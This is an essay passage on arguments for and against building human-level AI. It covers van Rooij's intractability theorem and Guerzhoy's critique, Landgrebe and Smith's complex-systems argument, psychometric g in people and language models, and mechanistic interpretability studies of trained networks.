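They call her task AI-by-Learning. She succeeds if, with probability at least δ(n), she finds a program A for which

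Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

n is the length of the description of a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in situation *s*. The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and ten are human-like, the chance is 1 per cent. The program has to beat that by the margin ε(n). Both δ(n) and ε(n) may shrink as situations become more complicated, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. With a margin of 1/n² and situations 100 bits long, a program that behaved like a person 1.01 per cent of the time would pass.

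Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately set this very low standard. They reason that if even this task is intractable, the real one must be at least as hard. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³. For an intractable problem, the number of steps eventually outgrows every such power. The table compares n³ with 2ⁿ, a typical exponential, on a computer that takes a billion steps a second.

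| n | Time for n³ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond |
| 30 | 27 microseconds | 1 second |
| 60 | 0.2 milliseconds | 37 years |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

Faster hardware hardly helps when the work grows exponentially. A computer a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more bits in the same time.

The proof uses an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which someone draws samples that each consist of a string of n bits and a label, 0 or 1. A promise comes with the samples that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of at most *k* bits predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length, however slow, is right more often than

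1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)),

where c is a constant between 0 and 1. The second case amounts to saying that no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to work out which case holds. Although the two cases could hardly be more different, Shuichi Hirahara's work from 2022 implies that telling them apart is intractable.

Van Rooij and colleagues then suppose that Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning, and show how to use it on Perfect-vs-Chance:

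1. Give the method the samples, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, with *K* equal to *k*.
2. Test the program it produces on fresh samples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". If not, answer "chance".

A good program exists in the "perfect" case but not in the "chance" case. In the perfect case, a method with a reasonable chance of finding one on each run will almost certainly find one after enough runs. Every step is fast, so a fast method for AI-by-Learning would give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance. Since there is no fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance, there can't be one for AI-by-Learning either.

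This conclusion depends on the belief that no fast method exists for Perfect-vs-Chance. Most computer scientists hold this belief, though it is unproved. The problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also yield fast methods for thousands of other problems for which no one has found one. Few critics would attack the theorem on this point.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which seems human in casual use but fails under rigorous testing. They apply this conclusion to single capacities, such as language and reasoning, as well as to whole minds. They also don't think engineers could build a mind piece by piece, because a fast way of making the pieces and fitting them together would be a fast way of making the whole.

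They reach nearly the same conclusion as the objection from the concept of intelligence, but without its first premise. They think scientists can make slow progress in explaining the mind as a computation, but they reject "makeism", their name for the belief that building a mind is enough to explain it. Their theorem covers only builders who work from samples of behaviour. It does not apply to someone who copies a brain from a scan, because a scan contains information that the samples lack.

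### Whether human behaviour is one of the hard cases

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that van Rooij and colleagues use the letter D for two different things. When they introduce the problem, D is the distribution of human situations and behaviours. In the proof, it is any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly. They prove that every fast learning method fails on some such distribution, but they needed to prove that every fast method fails on the distribution of human behaviour in particular.

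Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, illustrates the gap with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels of ImageNet photographs" throughout the proof leaves the mathematics unchanged, but the conclusion becomes that no computer can feasibly learn to label the photographs. Neural networks have labelled them well since 2012. Guerzhoy also gives a simpler example, which avoids the objection that those networks still fall short of human vision. A similar substitution would "prove" that a computer can't learn to tell whether a picture is, on average, darker or lighter than medium grey, an easy task.

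Problems that are hard in general often have easy cases. Guerzhoy mentions SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of "true" and "false" satisfies a given logical formula. SAT is NP-hard, but a fast method exists for formulas whose clauses have two terms each. Whether a particular formula is hard depends on its structure. Human behaviour has a lot of structure. For example, chess players nearly always make legal moves, and people rarely utter random strings of letters. Van Rooij and colleagues do not show whether this structure makes human behaviour easy to learn.

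For the same reason, Guerzhoy denies that the theorem gives a lower bound on how hard the real task is. Perfect data and a low standard made Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's, but requiring her method to work on any distribution may have made it much harder.

Van Rooij and colleagues could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, at least with pencil and paper, so some of their behaviour is as hard to predict as anything a computer does. For example, a spy might encrypt messages with a secret key. Guerzhoy answers that it is far from obvious that people can execute arbitrary algorithms in their heads. If they write down the intermediate steps and the data include them, the behaviour may become easier to learn. If the data leave out the key, nobody could learn to predict the messages, but this failure is uninteresting because the spy's own colleagues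 couldn't predict them without the key either, and that doesn't make them less intelligent.

Any repair of the proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of a learner to prefer some generalisations over others. Engineers designed convolutional networks, for instance, to respond to a pattern in much the same way wherever it appears in a picture, which makes photographs much easier for them to learn. Guerzhoy presents inductive bias as an obstacle to repairing the proof, not as another mistake in it. He accepts that nobody may ever find the right biases for human-level AI and that nobody has proved it is coming, but he argues that nobody has proved it impossible either.

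Useful biases can arise without an analysis of intelligence, although a defender of the construction premise might say that finding the right ones would require it. The designers of convolutional networks knew something about vision but had nothing like an account of how people see. Children got useful biases from evolution, which involved no analysis at all.

Children pose a difficulty for van Rooij and colleagues' argument. A child learns to behave as people do within about twenty years, from far less experience than Ingenia could draw on. If human thought is a form of computation, as the theorem assumes, then the child learns by an algorithm that is fast enough. Van Rooij and colleagues could fairly answer that a child starts with a human brain, which took evolution a very long time to produce, and that she learns by acting in the world as well as by observing it. Engineers may never find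 an equally good starting point. But finding one is a different problem from AI-by-Learning, and the theorem does not show that it is intractable.

Existing language models are also hard to square with the claim that every AI system falls below the theorem's low standard. If a behaviour is a typed reply, nearly all possible behaviours are gibberish, so one picked at random has almost no chance of being human-like. A model that gave a plausible reply even one time in a hundred would do far better than chance, and interrogators in San Diego picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real person. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough. Stricter tests may well reveal large differences between the model and people, but they would not show that the model does no better than chance. Success in short conversations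 does not refute the theorem, which describes what happens as situations grow without limit, but it does show that the theorem is a poor guide to which conversations a machine can handle.

Van Rooij and Guest restated the result in 2026 in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, citing the earlier theorem without a new proof and without discussing Guerzhoy's objection. In Radboud University's press release about the paper, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij says that training can never bring AI systems to human-level cognition and that technology companies "won't even be able to get close". The forecasts in the 2024 paper were mostly limited to the coming decades. Guerzhoy finds one possible answer in that paper and in a post by van Rooij, which is that the proof uses only distributions from which a computer can sample quickly. But this restriction still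 allows countless distributions that look nothing like human behaviour.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith's argument would apply even if human behaviour turned out to have a helpful structure, because they deny that any mathematics available to us can capture it. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, summarise their case as follows:

1. To build an AGI, engineers would need technology at least as intelligent as people.
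2. The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts what it will do.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
6. So an AGI is impossible.

They mean that it will never be possible, and they extend the claim to machines with the general abilities of a crow. They think Dreyfus was right about rule-based AI, but they base their own argument on the mathematics of complex systems rather than on his philosophy.

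Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, quotes their explanation of why these systems are so difficult. They say that complex systems are non-ergodic, so modelling them by averaging over space and time loses information, and that what such a system does next depends on more than its last step or two. Their main example is conversation. They hold that mastery of language is both necessary and sufficient for AGI, and that there is no distribution from which engineers could draw adequate training data, because each conversation depends on its own context and on what the speakers intend at that moment.

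The difficulty with averages is serious for any learner, human or machine, because the past may be a poor guide to a changing system. The dependence on earlier steps is less of a problem than it used to be, because a modern language model bases each word on thousands of earlier ones.

Landgrebe and Smith compare an AGI to a perpetual-motion machine. They consider the possibility that someone will invent a new mathematics for complex systems, but think this would take a greater advance than the calculus of Newton and Leibniz. They also point out that the eminent physicists Feynman and Heisenberg thought such an advance would never come.

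### Rapaport's objections

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, thinks Landgrebe and Smith confuse two meanings of "cannot". They may mean that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems, or that no method for doing so could ever exist. Their conclusion requires the second meaning, but most of their evidence supports only the first.

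Landgrebe and Smith cite the halting problem as an example of a real mathematical impossibility. The problem asks for a program that can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no such program exists, by showing that assuming one exists leads to a contradiction. Rapaport observes that Landgrebe and Smith offer no proof of this kind, only a survey of methods that fail and the opinions of great physicists. He notes that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either. Even a textbook on complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith rely on describes such systems as "algorithmic" and rejects the claim that nobody will ever understand them.

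He is right that this is not a mathematical proof. Landgrebe and Smith could instead make the weaker claim that a sufficient advance in mathematics is very unlikely, which would still be discouraging for anyone who hoped to emulate a brain. Their argument would then be a forecast, and its strength would depend on whether engineers need such an advance.

Rapaport doubts that they do, because he rejects the second step, that engineers have to emulate the human neurocognitive system. Two programs can sort the same list by different methods, and a machine might likewise get the same results as a brain by a different method. He also asks whose brain Landgrebe and Smith want engineers to emulate, since there is no generic one. People's abilities vary widely, and an AGI would only have to fall within that range.

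Rapaport also does not accept that the model has to be accurate in every detail. Landgrebe and Smith say that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. He replies that human drivers have no such proof, and that the cars should be judged by whether they have fewer serious accidents than people do. He also argues that a mind has to work with partial models. The pilot of a hot-air balloon, for example, needs to know the pressure and temperature of the gas, but a list of the positions of all its atoms would only distract her. People cope with a complex world although they understand little of it, so Landgrebe and Smith need to explain why a machine with equally partial knowledge could not.

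They do give one reason, which is that the results of even an approximate model of a complex system will "deviate exponentially from reality". Rapaport takes this as a claim about the time that exact modelling would require, but it reads more naturally as a claim about error. Small errors in the starting conditions keep doubling, which is why nobody can forecast the weather on a given day months ahead. Yet a weather model that runs for months still produces realistic storms and fronts, just not the ones that occur. To hold a conversation, a machine only has to say something a sensible person might say, not predict what a particular person would say, and it can correct its course whenever the other speaker replies. Exponential error would defeat an attempt to forecast someone's life from a scan of her brain, but it is a much weaker reason to think that a machine could not converse.

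Rapaport's most telling example for the construction premise comes from Landgrebe and Smith themselves. They count steam engines and computers among the systems that nobody can fully model, yet people build both. Engineers control the conditions in which these machines work and use rough models of the parts that matter. Landgrebe and Smith might answer that a steam engine has a narrow job, while an AGI would have to cope with whatever happens. That difference makes AGI a harder engineering problem, but the lack of a complete model does not prove that nobody can solve it.

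Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith's reasoning to an argument that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough, which overlooks rockets. He accepts that even combining trained networks with explicitly programmed common sense may not be enough, but thinks people may still need that combination to get to a method that works. He thought the language models of 2023 only appeared to understand, though he granted that ChatGPT arguably gave appropriate replies in any conversation. If it did, it had done something for which Landgrebe and Smith thought nobody could even begin to collect enough data. They could reply that a language model is only a partial model of language, and that a partial model is not enough for an AGI.

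Landgrebe and Smith agree that the human brain is a physical system and deny only that engineers could model it, so the brain's existence does not refute them. But evolution produced the brain without a model of it. If training can likewise produce a mechanism that nobody modelled in advance, their second step is false. They reply that a trained network is itself a mathematical model and has the limits of one. Their general argument does not establish how good a partial model can become, so we need experiments to find out how severe those limits are.

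### Computability and Gödel's theorem

In *Will AI Succeed?*, Rapaport (2022) also makes a positive case. He takes AI to be the study of how much of cognition is computable, where cognition includes perception, language, learning and planning. Since computability is a mathematical notion, he argues, only a mathematical or logical argument could show that some part of cognition is not computable. No such argument has won the general acceptance that the proof about the halting problem has. He concludes that there is no known logical or mathematical reason to think that AI won't succeed.

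This puts the burden of proof on the sceptic, but it gives little reason for optimism, because the lack of a proof that something is impossible does not make it likely. A more direct reason to think that human-like behaviour is computable is that a person lives for a limited time and can distinguish only a limited number of situations, so a long enough list could contain a sensible response to each, as in Block's imaginary machine. But nobody could store that list, so behaviour can be computable and still be impossible to produce that way in practice. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that cognition is computable and deny only that anyone could find the right program in time. Rapaport says he is not arguing about physical limits, so his argument does not answer theirs.

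In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas published the best-known attempt at the kind of proof Rapaport asks for, and Penrose developed it in two later books. Like Polanyi at the Manchester seminar, they use Gödel's theorem to argue that, for any machine, a human mathematician can see the truth of a sentence that the machine cannot prove. Suppose that the arithmetic statements a machine can prove are exactly the theorems of a consistent formal system F, and call the unprovable sentence G. The standard reply is that the mathematician can see only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and the machine can prove that too. To assert G outright, she has to know that F is consistent. If F fully described her own mathematical reasoning, it would be enormously complicated, and she might have no way of knowing whether it contained a contradiction. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), which applies incompleteness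 results to language models, also grants that human reasoning has this limit if it is a finite formal system.

If Lucas and Penrose were right, no computer program, whether written or trained, could match a human mathematician, even if we had a perfect definition of intelligence. Their argument would still allow for a machine that was not a computer. Penrose thinks that the brain depends on physical processes that no computer can reproduce. If so, engineers might one day build a machine that uses them too. Pointing to the brain as a machine that does mathematics therefore does not refute him, because one would first have to show that the brain computes, which he denies.

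## Whether mental abilities share a common factor in people and in machines

Critics who think intelligence is a set of separate abilities have to account for why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported this pattern in pupils' performance across school subjects in 1904, and later psychologists found it in tests of vocabulary, memory, spatial skill and speed. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means the scores have no tendency to rise together and 1 means they rise exactly in step. Researchers have found the pattern in many cultures, and also in dogs, deer and orangutans.

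Spearman thought one general ability, which he called *g*, contributed to performance on all the tests, and he likened it to mental energy. Other psychologists have suggested that *g* reflects mental speed or working memory. Most accept *g* as a description of the scores, but *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* describes a lively debate about what it means.

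### From correlations to a factor

Suppose that many people take three tests, and that every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. A psychologist rescales the scores so that each test has a variance of 1, which makes a total of 3. She then looks for the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from person to person, on the condition that the squares of the weights add up to 1. Since the tests are all alike here, each gets the same weight, 1/√3. The variance of the sum is

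(3 × 1 + 6 × 0.5) / 3 = 2,

where the 6 comes from counting each of the three pairs twice. This weighted sum, the first principal component, therefore has two thirds of the total variance. With *k* tests that all correlate at *r*, its share is (1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

The formula also shows why a large share means less when there are few tests, since even three unrelated tests would give a first component with a third of the variance. The percentage depends on the method too. Factor analysis, a related technique, sets aside the variance peculiar to each test. In the example, it finds one factor that accounts for half of the total variance and all of the variance the tests have in common. A researcher could therefore truthfully report 67, 50 or 100 per cent for the same scores.

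In people, the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variance in test scores. It does not depend much on the choice of tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites work in which separately constructed sets of tests gave general factors that correlated above 0.95.

### A common factor without a common cause

The same correlations can arise when nothing is common to all the tests. For example, three tests might draw on three unrelated mental processes, A, B and C. The score on the first test is the sum of A and B, the second is the sum of B and C, and the third is the sum of C and A. Any two tests then share one of their two processes, so they correlate at exactly 0.5. The first component again accounts for two thirds of the variance. Nobody could distinguish this case from Spearman's by looking at the correlations.

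Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory is an explanation of *g*. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* describes the theory as holding, roughly, that each question on an intelligence test requires several processes. Some, such as controlling attention, are useful for many kinds of task, while others are specific to one. No single process is necessary for every question.

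Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2006. In their mutualism model, abilities start out unrelated but help each other to develop, as a good vocabulary makes it easier to learn from books and reading adds to one's vocabulary. In the simplest version, with two abilities, their final levels are

x₁ = K₁ + c·x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + c·x₁,

where K₁ and K₂ are the levels that each would reach alone and *c* is the strength of the help. If K₁ and K₂ vary equally and independently from person to person, the finished abilities correlate at 2c / (1 + c²). With *c* at only 0.25, that is 0.47, about the figure for people.

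Neither explanation is generally accepted. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* reports that a century of research has produced no consensus on where *g* comes from or how it operates in the brain. It also describes criticisms of the idea that tests correlate because they sample overlapping processes. For example, repeating digits forwards and backwards are similar tasks, yet they often correlate only modestly, while some tasks that seem unrelated correlate highly. All the explanations may be partly right.

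A pattern across people is also different from an ability inside a person. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* points out that the theory of general intelligence treats *g*, which comes from comparing people, as something that operates within each of them. If everybody had exactly the same abilities, there would be no correlations and no *g*, but nobody would be any less intelligent.

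### Language models as test-takers

Researchers can run the same analysis on AI systems by treating models as the people and benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, as the tests. Studies since 2023 have consistently found that scores on different benchmarks are correlated, but they disagree about how many factors there are. *AI Cartography* (2026) says many leaderboards naively assume the opposite, that each benchmark measures a separate ability uncorrelated with the rest.

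Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and predicting text. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text, so these abilities do not always improve together. However, comprehension correlated moderately with both of the others, so a more general factor could still underlie all three. The statistical model fitted the scores poorly, as one would expect with only 29 language models, though a second method better suited to small samples gave similar groups.

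Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, also kept three components, which together captured about 97 per cent of the variance. The first, which they called general capability, was a weighted average of all the benchmarks. The second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly programming.

Ilić and Gignac downloaded scores for 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. Scores on different tests had an average correlation of 0.73, much higher than in people. They suggest that this is partly because the tests were long and reliable, and because models don't have moods or get tired. Despite these high correlations, one factor alone did not fit the scores well, and they had to add a smaller factor for knowledge and reading to get a good fit.

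The *ADELE technical blog* argues that such studies conflict because they do not meet the conditions for using the method. One condition is that the tests cover most of the relevant aspects of intelligence, and psychologists took decades to achieve this for people.

More recent studies have mostly found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) both used scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers. The percentages in the table come from different methods, so small differences between them mean little.

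| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33%, 31% and 17% for three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% for the general factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% for the only factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% for the first component |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% for the first component |

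Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, found a weaker first component in a more varied set of benchmarks. It captured about half of the variance, according to *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The second component was only borderline significant. Models scored highly on it if they were good at operating software and carrying out long tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the top five models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

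Epoch AI also publishes an index that places every model on one scale of capability. Ho and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the index is based on the assumption that a single number can represent each model's capabilities, though they accept that no single number can describe them fully. The index is a useful summary if there is a strong common factor, but it can't be independent evidence for that factor because it assumes a single scale from the start.

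Krakauer thinks that the common factor has been weakening. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80 per cent among the next seven, and 64 per cent among four released later, when developers began to specialise in reasoning. He acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a change. He also removed the first component from the scores on five benchmarks and found mostly negative correlations in what was left, averaging −0.24, which he takes as a sign of hidden specialisation. But when five tests have almost equal weights in the first component, the remainders must add up to about zero for each model, so their correlations will average about −0.25 whether or not any model specialises. It is more informative that scores on hard mathematics and hard science questions still rose together,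 as did those on school arithmetic and programming.

### Size, shared methods and similar tests

If a psychologist tested children aged four to sixteen together, vocabulary would correlate with shoe size, because both increase with age. Psychologists avoid this by comparing children of the same age. Studies of language models often mix small old models with large new ones, and almost any two benchmarks would rank such models in the same order. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* gives the example of a test with results from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025).

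Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in such studies is often a proxy for model size. Zhu reports that when Kearns removed the effect of size, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Developers of the newest models rarely publish their size, so Krakauer and Zhu adjusted for release date instead. Krakauer's first component fell from 90 to 77 per cent of the variance. Zhu's first factor fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent of the common variance, although the margin of error was so wide that there may have been no real fall. Abilities therefore still seem to have a strong tendency to rise together after these adjustments.

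The adjustments may also remove too much, since size is a real common cause of networks' abilities if larger networks learn nearly everything better. It is an unusual cause because developers can add connections to a network without knowing what intelligence is. Size is also not the whole explanation, and it correlated only 0.54 with general ability in Ilić and Gignac's sample.

The models are also less independent than people. Krakauer notes that developers train them on overlapping collections of Internet text and improve them with known benchmarks in mind. Near-copies of one model do not seem to inflate the first factor's share, which went up when Zhu kept only one version of each. But no statistical adjustment can show what would happen among machines built on quite different principles. If researchers added chess computers, pocket calculators and face-recognition programs to the sample,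 the correlations would shrink or turn negative, because each of those machines is very good at one thing and useless at the rest.

Similar tests produce high correlations too. Three of Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests measured knowledge, each in a different field, and correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99. None of the twelve tested spatial ability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* attributes the strong common factor it found partly to a defect in current benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing. Similarity of subject does not explain all of the correlation, though. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

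### One thing to analyse, or many

One version of the objection claims that there is no single thing to analyse. These results count against its strongest form, that mental abilities have nothing to do with one another. But they don't show that all intelligent beings share one property, because a family resemblance can also produce a strong common factor, as in the example of processes A, B and C.

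They also bear on Putnam's fear that researchers would have to write one clever program after another. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since a company that concentrated on software tasks did not get outstanding mathematics as a by-product. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence.

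In the contingent world Putnam would be partly right, because developers would have to pay to train each new ability, even if one training method worked for them all. A better test would be an unusual task that no developer had prepared for, but outsiders seldom know what a model was trained on.

Zhu did a similar small-scale test, predicting models' scores on benchmarks of paid work from their scores on the others. A simple average of the other scores explained 77 per cent of the variance, and three factors explained 81 per cent. With some other prediction methods, the three factors did no better than the average. One number therefore accounts for most of the differences between current models, but probably not all.

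A common factor leaves the other versions of the objection largely unaffected. It does not define intelligence, specify how to build anything, or help to decide whether intelligence depends on who is judging. It also can't show how intelligent a group of machines is, since Ilić and Gignac point out that the pattern appears at every level of ability. A hundred weak programs could have a stronger common factor than people do. The factor in machines also need not be the same as the one in people. *a four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index with human* questions whether people and models belong on one scale, because some tasks that are trivial for people are hard for models.

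## Whether trained systems can be analysed after they are built

A common factor describes how machines' test scores vary, but not what happens inside the machines. Researchers with access to a trained network can read every one of its connection strengths. The attempt to work out how trained networks produce their answers is called mechanistic interpretability. If researchers find a description of a network that is much shorter than the list of its connection strengths, they will have the analysis that its builders lacked, and the analysis premise will look weaker. There may be no such description, as von Neumann suspected for vision and Marr for problems with only a Type 2 theory. The analysis premise might then be true, but the construction premise would be false of whatever the network can do, because people have already built the network.

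### A network that learned to add

The clearest success comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 = 7. They gave it the answers to 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, but no instructions for adding. At first it memorised these examples and failed on the other pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose quickly to nearly 100 per cent, a delayed jump that researchers call "grokking".

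The network had more than 220,000 connection strengths, but Nanda and colleagues found that it used a simple method. It turns each number *a* into an angle wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. It then combines the angles for *a* and *b* with rules from school trigonometry, such as

cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb).

Finally, it gives each possible answer *c* a score made up of terms of the form

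cos(wₖ(a + b − c)).

A cosine is at its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, as it is when *c* is correct. The network used five values of *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One value would hardly separate right answers from wrong ones. With *k* = 14 alone, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer off by 8 scores 0.998. If all five values count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the wrong one about 1.4.

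Nanda and colleagues tested this account by interfering with the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from its scores made the answers much worse, while removing everything else cut the penalty for errors by 70 per cent. When they replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 units in one layer with short formulas, the penalty rose by only 3 per cent and accuracy did not change. The account also explained the sudden jump in accuracy. The network had been building its method for thousands of passes before the jump, which came as training removed the memorised answers.

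So a trained network can have a short, exact description that nobody wrote beforehand. But people could already define this task exactly, which they can't do for conversation or judgement. The analysis also took a lot of manual work, and Nanda and colleagues think larger networks will need automated methods.

Later work shows how easily researchers can miss a short description. Networks also learn to multiply modulo a prime, but their workings seemed to involve every possible frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the use of a mathematical tool suited to addition. Modulo a prime, every number except zero is a power of some fixed number, so two numbers can be multiplied by adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which is 1. When the network is analysed in terms of these exponents, only a few frequencies matter.

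However, an account of one network may not fit another. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found a similar use of trigonometry in an image-generating network that learned to add numbers shown as pictures. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that earlier researchers got different mechanisms for the same sums by changing the training settings, and looks for one abstract algorithm common to them all.

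### Tracing the steps in a language model

Language models are far larger, and nobody can define their task so exactly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. Because a single unit in such a model often responds to many unrelated things, the researchers trained a substitute for parts of the model. The substitute has 30 million "features", many of which respond to something a person can name, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers traced which features influenced which others, then tested the result by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

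In one test, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route. In another test, the model had to write a line of verse rhyming with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the line began, and when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

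Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, their findings cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The substitute doesn't match the original exactly, and the method doesn't explain how the model selects which earlier words to draw on. Their most consistent finding was that the mechanisms are complex. They write that apparently only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe them faithfully. This fits von Neumann's suspicion, but an imperfect tool could also make a mechanism look more complicated than it is, as the wrong tool did for multiplication. Lindsey and colleagues expect better methods to replace theirs.

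### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a pattern that holds across many tasks. They measured how a small change in a model's internal state affects what it is likely to write, at once or later. For each layer ℓ of the model they calculated

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

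where h_ℓ,t is the list of numbers that represents the model's state at that layer when it is processing token *t*, h_final,t′ is its state at the last layer for the same or a later token, and E is an average over positions in a thousand prompts. Multiplying a state by J_ℓ, and applying the model's usual output step, gives a ranked list of the words that the state generally disposes the model to use. Gurnee and colleagues call this tool the Jacobian lens.

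In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens detected "nine" in the intermediate layers and "seven" in later ones, though neither word appeared in the copied text. In another, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. The lens detected "soccer", and when the researchers swapped this for "rugby", the model named rugby.

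The researchers split the model's representations of various concepts into a word-like part and the rest. The word-like part of the model's state accounts for at most 10 per cent of its variation, but it has a large effect on what the model reports. Swapping in another concept's word-like part put that concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 5 per cent. When the researchers suppressed the word-like part, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

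This is closer to a theory of how the model reasons than the diagram for Dallas is, because it applies to many tasks, but it leaves most of the model's skill unexplained. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment with a Spanish passage. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the word-like part, the model labelled the passage French but continued it in Spanish. Its ability to write Spanish evidently did not depend on the part that the lens can read. Polanyi said that people know more than they can tell, and the same seems to be true of this model.

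The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop. They call the result a landmark but point out that the model largely lacks the self-sustaining activity that keeps a thought going in a brain. In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and three other researchers add that a workspace in the traditional theory connects separate specialised modules, and that nobody has shown that the model has such modules.

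The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* is harsher. It calls the method an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness and complains that the paper will probably never go through peer review. The analysis premise doesn't depend on whether the model is conscious. The post's more relevant complaint is that researchers often give human names to what they find in language models without the controls needed to rule out more ordinary explanations. The swaps partly answer this complaint, because they changed the model's answers in ways the researchers had predicted. Neel Nanda, who now leads a team at Google DeepMind, also replicated some of the findings on an openly available model from outside Anthropic.

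### A chip that neuroscientists' methods could not explain

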